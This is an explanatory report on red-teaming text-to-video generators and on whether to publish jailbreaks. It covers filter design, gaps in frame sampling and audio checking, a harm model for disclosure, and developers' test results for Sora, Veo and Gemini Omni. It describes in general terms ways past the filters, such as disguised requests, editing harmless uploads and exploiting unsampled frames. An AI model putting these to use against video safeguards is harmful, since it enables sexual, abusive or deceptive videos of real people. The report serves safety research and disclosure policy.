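# Red-teaming text-to-video models and deciding whether to publish the attacks

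## How video generators are guarded and what red teaming tests

A text-to-video model is an AI model that makes a video from a written description, sometimes with a starting image. Companies such as Google and Runway sell access to these models. A deployed video generator is the whole product, including the model and its filters and rules. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it produce what it should not. Developers red-team their generators before release. Outside researchers do it too, frequently without an invitation, and often publish the attacks that worked. Supporters of publication argue that it makes video generators safer because developers repair weaknesses that everyone knows about. Critics worry that publishing a method makes misuse easier.

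### The path of a request

A request normally passes through three stages. An input filter checks the user's text and any uploaded image or video. The model then makes the video. An output filter checks the finished video, or some of its frames, before the user sees anything. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes this order for the ordinary models of Runway, an AI video company.

*T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defences, compares several kinds of input filter. One is a simple keyword list, which blocks any request that contains a listed word. Another is a language model that scores each request for harmfulness between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. The keyword list is fast and takes little compute, but it matches words rather than meanings, so it misses harmful requests phrased in harmless words and blocks some innocent ones.

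Some protection is also built into the model itself. Runway filters its training data and then trains the model further to avoid certain kinds of content. This layer is slow to change because retraining is expensive, as Liang and colleagues point out, and it can make the model worse at handling harmless requests. A developer who learns of a new attack will therefore usually change the filters outside the model first.

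OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025 with an output filter that had several parts. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, automated classifiers scanned video frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. A separate AI model, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its content rules, also judged the result. OpenAI justified this second line of defense by saying that users might get around the first.

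When a user watches a video while the model is still generating it, no filter can check the whole video first. Runway therefore built a system that sends frames to a fast classifier during the stream and stops the stream if the classifier finds a problem. This check takes under half a second on average, and a full check follows before the user can download or share the video. McDowell reports that in Runway's own tests, borderline requests that had passed the input filter sometimes briefly showed forbidden nudity before the stream stopped.

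All of this assumes that the company runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without filters. The only remaining safeguards are then the ones the developer trained into the model, and a user with some skill can try to remove those with further training.

Video generators also have safeguards beyond filters. Runway, for example, automatically suspends users who repeatedly break its rules. Researchers who probe the public product send much the same requests as people misusing it, so an automated system has little basis for telling them apart. This problem has led to interest in a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith.

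Provenance marks help people identify generated videos after they leave the product. Sora attached metadata under C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, and put a moving watermark on downloaded videos. Google puts SynthID, a watermark that software can detect but viewers cannot see, in every video from its Gemini Omni model, according to Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*. These marks help journalists and platforms expose false footage. They do much less for the victim of a fake sexual video, who can be humiliated even if nobody believes the video is real.

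Companies also limit how users can use the likeness of real people, and these limits have changed. At launch, Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature that let others use their likeness. By March 2026, users could upload photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter filters to videos made from these photographs, but it relied on the uploader's word for consent instead of getting it from the person shown. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Google refuses uploaded images of certain recognisable people, and in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom it also refuses images of minors.

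### The harms at stake

Sexual imagery of real people without their consent is the clearest example of a harm that a filter cannot fully detect, because a video that two adults agreed to may look exactly like one that one of them never knew about. The likeness rules exist largely for this reason.

Abuse imagery of children needs no such context, and its volume has grown fast. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports that analysts at this British charity, which searches for such material online, found 3,440 AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*. These counts include only videos the analysts found and don't identify the tool used to make each one, so they don't show how many came from products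 with filters and how many from open-weight models.

Violence, from gore to terrorist propaganda, is also a concern, as are impersonation and false news footage. *T2VSafetyBench*, a 2024 benchmark (a standard set of test requests) by Miao, Zhu and colleagues, mentions a fake video in which Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, appeared to make crude remarks. OpenAI conceded in its account of Sora 2 that some deceptive content depends so much on context that classifiers cannot easily detect it. A clip of a flooded street that is harmless in a film becomes harmful when it is presented as news from a town that hasn't flooded.

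To decide what to test, Miao and colleagues reviewed the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and surveyed dozens of people who work on AI safety. They settled on 14 kinds of risk, ranging from pornography to trademark infringement. A single percentage for all 14 therefore combines harms of very different severity. Child sexual abuse has no separate category. In many countries, producing material that depicts it is a crime even for testers.

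People also disagree about which videos are harmful. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches* that Meta first judged AI videos on Facebook of coaches abusing young athletes to be within its standards, then changed its mind under the same rules when the journalist followed up. Any test that counts harmful videos has the same difficulty, because it depends on similar judgments.

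### Why video is harder to test than still images

An image generator's output filter checks a single picture. In OpenAI's image product, for instance, a monitor examines the final image before the user sees it. A ten-second video at 24 frames a second contains 240 pictures whose order matters, and it now usually has sound as well.

Miao and colleagues use the term "temporal risk" for videos whose individual frames look innocent but whose sequence does not. They distinguish between actions that become objectionable only as they unfold, objects that change into something offensive, and elements that acquire their meaning when a viewer connects them, such as successive screens of text that together form an insult. McDowell makes the same observation from Runway's side, and it is why the company checks a live video again as a whole once it is complete.

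Checking every frame with a capable model costs money and time, so filters and testers commonly check a sample. OpenAI described its checks on Sora as covering "multiple video frames", and Runway sends "frames" of the live stream to its classifier, but neither description gives a rate. The judge in Miao and colleagues' benchmark samples one frame per second. In a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second, that is about ten frames out of 240, and something that appears only briefly can fall between two of them. Liang and colleagues regard frame-by-frame checking as unreliable because harmful content may appear in a single frame or be scattered over separate moments.

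Sound can make a video harmful even when every frame is unobjectionable, for example when the harm lies entirely in the words of a politician at a lectern. OpenAI scanned transcripts of the generated speech, which catches forbidden words but is a poor way to tell whose voice is speaking. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) reports that the model can change what a person says in an existing video, and that in May 2026 Google withheld this function while it studied how to offer it safely. The AI judge in the benchmark just described sees only sampled frames and the text of the request, so it does not assess sound.

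Testing video generators also costs more than testing image generators. Google's price list puts Gemini Omni Flash at about $0.10 per second of video at standard resolution, and an image from one of its image models at about $0.034, so a ten-second clip costs as much as some 30 images. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests and allows ten tries for each (the attempt budget). If every try yields a clip, the experiment costs about $1,000 with video and about $34 with images. Prices are falling: *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a 30% cut in November, along with 15-second clips. If the cut applies to the rate per second, a full-length clip still costs about a dollar. Longer clips also take longer to generate. Video is demanding for developers to run as well, and OpenAI closed Sora because it used too much computing power, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could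 not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026).

High prices burden testers more than misusers, because a tester needs many videos to estimate how often an attack works, while a misuser may need only one.

### Who does the testing

Developers have the best access to the models they test. Google had specialist teams from outside the model's development team look for weaknesses in Gemini Omni Flash by hand, and added automated red teaming to broaden the testing. Runway also combines manual and automated testing before a launch. Developers can also test parts of a product separately in ways that outsiders cannot. To test the filters of Sora 2, OpenAI generated videos with a version of the model that does not refuse requests and then measured what the filters caught.

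Companies also invite outsiders to test their models, normally under a contract that sets what they may see and publish. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* describes external red teaming of the first Sora. For Sora 2, the company used external testers from its Red Team Network, who requested forbidden content such as nudity, extremism and self-harm, tried forbidden uploads and attempted to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI then adjusted its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds. Most of what the public knows about this work comes from OpenAI itself.

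Uninvited outsiders have access only to the public product. They carry out black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. They do not know how the filters work, but they can reword a request after each result and try again. If they succeed, they have found a jailbreak, an input that gets a guarded model to produce content its rules forbid.

Liang and colleagues put the aim of a jailbreak into a formula. Let x be the request and v₁, …, v_T the frames of the resulting video. Let D(x) be the score that the input filter gives to the request, and R(vₜ) a score for how badly frame t breaks the rules. The attack succeeds if

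D(x) ≤ τ_D and R(vₜ) ≥ τ_R for at least one t,

where τ_D and τ_R are fixed thresholds. In words, the request gets past the input filter and at least one frame of the video is bad enough. The definition is convenient and rather narrow. A video whose harm lies only in the order of its frames, or in its sound, does not count as a success. There is also no output filter in the formula, so a video can satisfy it that the product would never have shown to the user.

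Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack yields a video judged harmful. An AI model, called a judge model, often makes that judgment because watching thousands of videos is slow and unpleasant for people. Miao and colleagues had human reviewers check their judge, GPT-4, and found a correlation above 0.75 between its judgments and the reviewers' in most of their categories.

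Outside testers can also repeat their tests. In October 2026 the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, repeated disinformation tests it had run in the spring on six still-image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company.

### What someone who finds a weakness can do

Employees report their findings to their employer, and invited testers must follow their contract. Uninvited outsiders can choose whom to tell and how much to disclose.

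Saying nothing gives misusers no help, but it leaves the weakness open to whoever finds it next. A private report lets the developer fix the weakness, but the developer can choose to do nothing, and users and other developers never learn of the problem. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, so the problem doesn't stay secret indefinitely. In full disclosure, the finder publishes the weakness and its details without waiting for a fix, so developers, rival companies and misusers all learn of it at the same time. A finder may also start with a private report and go public if the developer doesn't answer.

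Researchers can also publish their results but withhold the method. Readers then learn that a generator is weak, and perhaps how weak, but not how to exploit it. However, other researchers cannot easily check the claim or build a defence against the attack. Withholding can be partial. Miao and colleagues published their code and findings but release their jailbreak requests only to researchers who ask for them. They produced those requests with attack methods already published for image generators, so a determined reader could still find the methods in the earlier papers.

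Whether publishing an attack leaves less harm than withholding it depends partly on uplift, which is how much the published method adds to what a misuser could already do. Uplift may be small if an open-weight model with no filter can make similar videos, and larger if the guarded product makes far more convincing ones. The choice also depends on how much protection publication brings, which is determined by whether developers act on what they read and whether their fixes stop more than the one attack in the paper.

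## Theory: when publishing an attack reduces harm

Both sides of the dispute generally accept that a paper describing an attack can help developers and misusers, but they disagree about how much it helps each. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) traces such disagreements to differing beliefs and values. For jailbreaks of video generators, a short calculation shows which beliefs matter most.

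### The two arguments

The case for publishing begins with the claim that secrecy offers little protection. A black-box attack requires only an account, so people who want to misuse the model can find the attack themselves, and they have no reason to report it. A developer who is told privately can delay the fix, because customers don't know about the weakness and the people shown in harmful videos often aren't customers. Once the attack is public, journalists, buyers and regulators can ask why it still works. Publication also reaches people the finder wouldn't think to contact, such as developers of rival generators and researchers who build defences.

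*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), which advises researchers who attack language software, extends the case for publishing to working code. It argues that malicious hackers will always make time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are short of time and struggle without clear examples. It also recommends warning affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication.

AI researchers had much the same argument in 2019, after OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how critics of the delay drew on ideas from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. A University of Washington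 team published the code for Grover, its system for writing fake news, because they thought defenders needed to study the threat.

One argument against publishing is that many people who would misuse a generator may lack the skill or patience to discover an attack but could follow a published one. The developer can get everything it needs for a repair from a private email. The public may not learn much from publication either. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that sounding the alarm is redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, and after several papers on failing filters, another is unlikely to surprise anybody.

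Nobody can withdraw a published method if the repair turns out to be poor. The people harmed may have had no part in the decision to publish. For example, a woman's former partner might use the method to make a sexual video of her, and a repair that arrives a month after the video has spread would help her little.

### A simple model

Suppose K misusers already know an attack, and A more would learn it from a paper. The developer fixes the weakness after T₀ days if nobody publishes and after T₁ days if somebody does. If every misuser does equal harm per day until the fix, the total harm is proportional to K × T₀ without publication and to (K + A) × T₁ with it. Publishing therefore reduces harm only when

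(K + A) / K < T₀ / T₁.

The left side is the factor by which publication increases the number of misusers, and the right side is the factor by which it shortens the wait for a fix.

With the hypothetical values K = 20, T₀ = 300 and T₁ = 30, 20 misusers have the attack for 300 days if it isn't published, which makes 6,000 misuser-days. If it is published, the fix comes after 30 days, so the total reaches 6,000 only if 200 misusers have the attack. Publishing therefore helps if it adds fewer than 180 misusers (A < 180).

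A private report is better than either choice if the developer acts on it, because the fix comes early and no newcomers learn the attack in the meantime. The table compares the options for A = 80.

| What happens | Calculation | Misuser-days |
|---|---|---|
| The finder stays silent | 20 × 300 | 6,000 |
| The finder publishes at once | 100 × 30 | 3,000 |
| The finder reports privately and the developer fixes the weakness in 30 days | 20 × 30 | 600 |
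| The finder reports privately, the developer does nothing, and the finder publishes after 90 days | 20 × 90 + 100 × 30 | 4,800 |

The last two rows are the good and bad outcomes of coordinated disclosure. Immediate publication results in 3,000 misuser-days either way. With these numbers, reporting privately first does less expected harm if the chance that the developer acts is above about 43%. Even the bad outcome is better than silence. A finder who has seen a company ignore earlier reports could reasonably give that company less time before publishing, or none.

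The example assumes that newcomers could not have done the same harm without the paper. If nine in ten of them could already do it by other means, perhaps with an open-weight model, then only one in ten adds any harm, and the limit on A rises from 180 to 1,800. This is the reasoning behind the claim that publication gives misusers little uplift. But the higher limit holds only if the original 20 have no such alternative. If nine in ten of them could also switch to another tool, the fix prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the limit falls back to 180. Anyone who argues that harmful videos are easy to make elsewhere therefore has to accept that fixing this generator prevents less harm.

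Publishing an attack adds harm without preventing any if the weakness is never fixed, if the developer would have fixed it just as quickly without the paper, or if no misuser already knew the attack or would have found it before the fix.

The model is too simple in several ways. Readers don't all learn an attack on the day of publication, so a quick fix may arrive before most of them have tried it, which favours publishing. But people who have learned a method can adapt it after the fix and attack again. The attack may also transfer to other products. Publication then helps people misuse those products, but it also warns the products' developers, which a private report to the first company would not have done.

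Publishing attacks may also reduce harm through public pressure. A company that expects embarrassing papers may test more thoroughly before its next release, and buyers who read the papers may choose a generator with better safeguards. T₁ doesn't capture these benefits because they come with later products. They could justify publishing an attack even when the sum for that attack alone is against publishing, but anyone who makes this argument needs evidence that companies and buyers respond this way.

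### What software security has measured

Both sides borrow from an older debate about software flaws, which vendors repair by releasing patches that users install. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, analysed disclosure with a mathematical model, without data. In their model, a planner acting in the public interest sets a protected period during which the flaw stays secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Because the vendor bears only part of the losses that attacks cause its customers, it typically patches later than would be best for society. The planner can make the vendor patch sooner by shortening the protected period. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

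The best policy in this model is a deadline somewhere between immediate disclosure and indefinite secrecy. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimates that a vendor is nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment after a flaw becomes public as before. The study combined records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws, with records from SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued them.

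If that chance is constant over time, the average wait falls to about two fifths of what it was. In the worked example, T₁ would then be 120 days instead of 30, and the limit on A would drop from 180 to 30. If publication brought in 80 newcomers, it would double the harm, from 6,000 misuser-days to 12,000. The estimate supports the belief that publicity speeds repairs, but the effect is much smaller than the tenfold one in the example. The estimate is also observational, so if people tend to publish flaws that are easier to fix, the true effect is smaller still.

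Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured the other side of the inequality, the growth in attacks. They used data from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's antivirus software. They listed malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched download records to see when each file first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited became public, attackers had known of the flaw in advance.

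They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as exploited before disclosure. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. In that time, 15 of the 18 flaws exposed fewer than 1,000 of the computers to attack. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

This result gives some support to each side. Attackers knew about these flaws for months while the public didn't, so secrecy was not protecting everyone. But there were far more attacks after disclosure. If harm were proportional to the number of attacks, then after a hundred-thousand-fold rise, a fix that would otherwise have taken 312 days would have to arrive within about four and a half minutes for disclosure to reduce harm. After a twofold rise, it would have to arrive in less than 156 days.

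Harm almost certainly grew less than the number of attacks did. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, but a detection often means that the software caught the file, and some of the targeted computers already had the patch. The method also missed attacks whose files differed from copy to copy, so the early counts may be too low and the estimated growth too high.

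The 18 flaws are also a selected group, since attackers were already using all of them. For flaws without earlier attacks, K starts at zero and publication looks worse. Bilge and Dumitras found that 42% of the flaws that attackers eventually used against computers in their data came under attack within 30 days of disclosure, which suggests that attackers follow the announcements.

This did not settle the debate among security researchers. Bilge and Dumitras note that supporters of full disclosure expect attacks to rise and count on the rise to make vendors patch. Among the earlier studies they cite, Ozment and Schechter's concluded that disclosure improves security, but Rescorla's found no comparably strong evidence. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker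 can easily search for unknown flaws. Such a hacker will attack with or without an announcement, so in the terms used above, K is large whatever the finder does, and A is small.

### Why AI may differ from software

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers adopted the conclusions of this debate without checking whether its conditions hold for AI. Those conditions favour publishing software flaws. A vendor can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw on their own.

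Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace each building's entire lock system, and locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible. Some viruses have no vaccine, so publishing how to make them helps defenders very little.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, AI misuse often resembles these harder cases because it exploits the way people live rather than an error in code. In their example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects AI-generated speech might help, but using it on phone calls could require surveillance and would sometimes flag real callers. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. Shevlane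 and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

Fixes for a video generator can fall short in the same ways. A partial fix might block the requests in a paper but not variations on them. Suppose that in the earlier example, with A = 80, the fix stops only 90% of the harm and the misusers carry on with the rest. Over a year, publishing then leads to the equivalent of 6,350 misuser-days, while staying silent leads to 6,130. Publishing halved the harm when the fix was perfect, but now slightly increases it because the 80 newcomers keep misusing the model.

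The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it. Sometimes no technical fix is possible, because the harm depends on consent or context that a filter cannot detect.

Part of this argument is weaker when applied to jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing mainly about research that gives people a new ability, such as generating text that passes for human writing, whereas a jailbreak paper usually concerns a weakness in a product that one company runs on its own computers. They list central control as a factor that favours defence, because a change to a website takes effect for everyone at once. Similarly, when a company updates the filters of a deployed video generator, no user has to install anything, so in that respect the generator is easier to repair than Windows was in 2012. This reasoning doesn't cover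 partial fixes, however, and it fails for open-weight models.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) considers whether releasing whole AI models helps attackers more than defenders. It concludes that it does, but only tentatively, because so many factors affect the outcome. It maintains, however, that openness favours attackers more in AI than in ordinary software.

Shevlane and Dafoe also explain why the number of newcomers depends on what a researcher publishes. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Code widens this zone to include less skilled people. This qualifies the argument in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that malicious hackers will rebuild an attack anyway. Capable hackers may, but publishing code also gives a working tool to people who couldn't rebuild the attack. A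 paper that reports only that a generator failed, and how often, should produce far fewer newcomers than one that includes code.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how withholding an open-weight model affects different groups of misusers. If members of a group find a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, the share still without one after t years is e^(−λt), and a release would help these people. For sophisticated adversaries, the paper assumes a baseline rate of 0.95 rather than measuring it, which leaves about 39% of them without a substitute after a year. Opportunistic misusers have few other routes and find substitutes at a rate close to zero, so nearly all of them would gain from a release. By the same reasoning, withholding a jailbreak does little against determined experts but may do a lot against casual misusers, so the decision to publish depends partly on which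 group causes more of the harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the argument that their own paper changes little because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons that way, all of them publish, so each should ask what rule it would want the whole field to follow.

Progress in AI may also favour short deadlines and fast repairs. Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for coordinated disclosure to work in software: attackers don't yet know the flaw, the vendor patches it before attackers rediscover it, and users install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to the flaw. AI agents weaken all three because they find flaws easily and turn patches into attacks in hours rather than days or weeks. The third condition matters less for a hosted video generator, whose users install nothing. But if agents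 can also find jailbreaks easily, K will grow quickly even when nobody publishes. Papers then add fewer newcomers, and a long private deadline provides less protection.

### The quantities that evidence must supply

Applying the model to a real attack requires knowing how many misusers already have the attack, how many more would learn it from a paper, how soon and how well the developer would fix it, and how much it helps misusers compared with other tools.

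K and A are hard to count because misusers hide. Most readers of a technical paper are not misusers, so downloads and citations are poor measures of A. But the inequality requires only the ratio (K + A) / K. A developer with good logs, which outsiders don't have, could estimate this ratio by comparing how often people used the attack in the weeks before and after publication, excluding traffic from researchers repeating the experiment. Bilge and Dumitras made a similar comparison for software.

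Outsiders can do more to measure fixes by repeating an attack after they tell the developer and recording when it stops working. They should also try variations, since testing only the original requests would not reveal that a fix is partial. T₀ is harder to measure because once an attack is public, nobody can observe how long the developer would have taken to fix the weakness without the paper. The best substitute is to compare many published weaknesses with many that stayed private, as researchers did with the CERT/CC records.

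To measure uplift, testers would have to give the same harmful requests to open-weight models and other available tools and compare the results with the jailbroken product's output. They would also need to know which tools misusers can actually operate. People who found the attack themselves may be able to use different tools from people who would only learn of it from a paper, and as the example with the limits of 180 and 1,800 showed, that difference can determine whether publishing reduces harm.

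## What developers report about their own testing

Developers hold their products' logs and know when each repair took effect, so they could measure many of the quantities in the theory of disclosure. They report their testing mostly in system cards or model cards, which accompany a new model and describe its risks. OpenAI has published more figures than Google or Runway, but those figures are for a product it no longer sells.

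### The first Sora

OpenAI opened Sora to the public in December 2024. According to OpenAI's card for that release, outside testers in nine countries had worked on the product since September and examined more than 15,000 generations. The acknowledgements name 20 people and one company, ScaleAI. An earlier round of testing, at the start of 2024, covered the model without the product's safeguards.

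The testers asked for sexual, violent, illegal and misleading content, openly and in disguised form. They uploaded many kinds of images and videos, including some of public figures, and tried Sora's editing tools separately and in combination. They found gaps in the input and output filters. They also found that editing could turn a harmless upload into a forbidden video, so OpenAI needed stronger checks on the result as well as the upload.

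OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and adjusting its blocklists and classifier thresholds. It also limited uploads of people to a subset of users, whom it monitored closely. The card outlines some tactics that worked until OpenAI built defences against them. In effect, OpenAI practised coordinated disclosure on its own product by fixing weaknesses before describing them publicly. This is evidence that private reports can lead to repairs, at least when the company has asked for them and is preparing a launch. OpenAI doesn't say how long any repair took.

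The card gives counts for some of its results. OpenAI tested a classifier that detects children on nearly 5,000 images. It recognised 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images of children (97.9%). It also flagged 323 of 1,050 cartoons and other unrealistic images of children, which OpenAI's policy allowed if they weren't sexual. The counts let readers find what appears to be a minor error that they could not have found from the percentages alone. The accuracies printed for realistic and fictitious adults appear to have been swapped, since each matches the other group's counts.

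The test for nudity and suggestive content was much smaller, with about 200 harmful samples per category. The input checks stopped 97.25% of them, and the input and output checks together stopped 97.59%. About five or six samples therefore passed the input checks, and about five passed both. The output checks stopped at most one or two videos that the input checks had missed, which is too few to judge how well they work. Even if the 200 samples were typical of real requests, the true combined rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere between about 94% and 99%.

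OpenAI also tested a filter for deceptive election content on about 500 AI-written requests. The filter caught 98.23% of the harmful ones, but about one in nine of the requests it flagged was harmless (88.80% precision).

According to the card, the child-safety classifiers examined two frames per second of finished video, and the election check examined one. OpenAI left sampling rates out of its card for Sora 2. Publishing them helps researchers judge a filter, but it also shows people who want to misuse the model how much of a video goes unexamined, so developers face the disclosure dilemma on a small scale when they write their own reports.

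### The artists' protest

OpenAI also gave artists and film-makers early access to Sora. By OpenAI's count, more than 300 users from over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months.

On 26 November 2024, some of these artists put a page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that let anyone make videos with Sora. In an open letter, they objected that OpenAI, then valued at $150 billion, was using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity, and that they needed the company's approval before sharing what they made. OpenAI cut off access within hours. A spokesperson replied that taking part was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool.

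The reply addresses a charge of coercion, but the artists complained mainly about pay and control. OpenAI's card, published two weeks later, gives some support to their first complaint. It lists data from the early-access programme as one of three sources of requests for OpenAI's safety tests, along with red teamers and GPT-4, so the artists were helping to test the filters.

Their second complaint matters to anyone using such programmes as evidence. If a company approves what early users show, the public sees only a selection of results, and the company has most reason to hold back the failures. Early users may also have different goals from red teamers. The artists told OpenAI that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, and OpenAI then let paying users download videos without one, though it kept the hidden metadata.

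### Sora 2 and its table of results

OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025 after its own staff and its Red Team Network had tested it. At first, OpenAI admitted users by invitation and restricted uploads of videos and of images showing realistic people. Outsiders could confirm these limits by trying the product, so the system card's claims about them are the easiest to trust. By March 2026, OpenAI had loosened the limits and users could upload photographs of family and friends.

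For each of six categories, the card reports the share of harmful content that the safeguards blocked and the share of harmless content that they allowed. OpenAI needs both measurements because a filter that blocked everything would score 100% on the first but be useless. The table converts these percentages into mistakes per 1,000.

| Category | Harmful content blocked | Harmless content allowed | Harmful let through, per 1,000 | Harmless refused, per 1,000 |
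|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 40 | 38 |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 16 | 24 |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 3 | 54 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 49 | 30 |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 45 | 13 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 32 | 9 |

In the violence and gore category, the safeguards would let through 49 out of 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly refuse 30 out of 1,000 harmless ones.

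Real users don't send harmful and harmless requests in equal numbers. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. Among 100,000 requests, the safeguards would stop 951 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly refuse 2,970 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so about three refusals in four would be mistakes. The real share of mistaken refusals is probably lower, because testers tend to choose harmless requests that look suspicious. But the example shows why a company can't tighten its filters after each new attack paper without losing some innocent customers.

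The rows also reflect different tradeoffs. For self-harm, OpenAI let through only 3 harmful videos per 1,000 and refused 54 harmless ones. For extremism, it let through more harmful videos but refused far fewer harmless ones. Lowering the threshold on the same classifier blocks more harmful videos but also more harmless ones, so a high blocking rate alone doesn't prove that a classifier is good.

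Several things make the table hard to interpret. The test requests came from red teaming, which OpenAI also used to tune the filters, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the test requests out of that tuning. If it didn't, the scores partly measure how well the filters handle attacks already used to tune them. OpenAI says there were thousands of requests in total but gives no count for each category, so readers can't calculate margins of error as they can for the first Sora. The table has no row for child safety or fraud, although the card discusses both as risks.

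The percentages also don't account for repeated attempts. If each attempt at a violent video had an independent 4.9% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.951¹⁰, or about 39%. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter may reject every version of one request and pass every version of another, and a person who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than this calculation predicts. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it allowed, so a reader can't tell how likely a determined user is to succeed. Outside experimenters usually count successful attacks on the finished product, which is one reason their success rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

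Nobody can now settle these questions by testing the public product again. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company intended to bring Sora back, but in November a notice on OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), still listed it as unavailable.

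### Google, Runway and their rivals

Google remains in the market and announced its latest video model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, on 5 November 2026 (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's safety and performance documents, lists a card for the model with the same date.

The May 2026 card for the model's predecessor, Gemini Omni Flash, lists manual and automated red teaming, evaluations during and after training, and a safety review before release. It does not report how much testing Google DeepMind did, what the testing found or what changed. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni*, repeats the card's description almost word for word.

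Google wrote much more about an older model, Veo 3, which it released in May 2025. Google's technical report, *Veo*, describes tests by a group outside the development team, and the results of these tests informed the decision to release the model. The group kept its test requests separate from those used in training and development. This strengthens the tests, because developers can't tune a filter to requests they have never seen. OpenAI's card for Sora 2 does not mention this precaution.

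Google reports that its safeguards "effectively reduced content safety violations" but gives no rates, so the drop could have been from 40% to 30% or from 4% to 0.1%. Google gives more detail about bias. It generated 2,240 videos, 16 for each of 140 professions, and found that the model tended to show people with lighter skin when the request did not specify race.

Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) is also more exact about quality than about safety. Google compared people's preferences for videos from Veo 3 and named rivals, including Sora, Kling and MiniMax, on a public set of 1,003 requests for video and 527 for video with sound. It published no comparison of how often each generator makes something harmful, so buyers could not use the card to choose the safest product. The theory that publicity rewards safer companies depends on buyers having that safety information.

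Google's testers found that Veo 3 could make quite good deepfakes from a photograph, but that dedicated deepfake tools made better ones and gave users more control, especially over speech. For that kind of misuse, a jailbreak of Veo 3 would have added little to what people could already do. Such findings go out of date quickly. A year later, Gemini Omni Flash could alter speech in existing videos, though Google withheld that function at launch.

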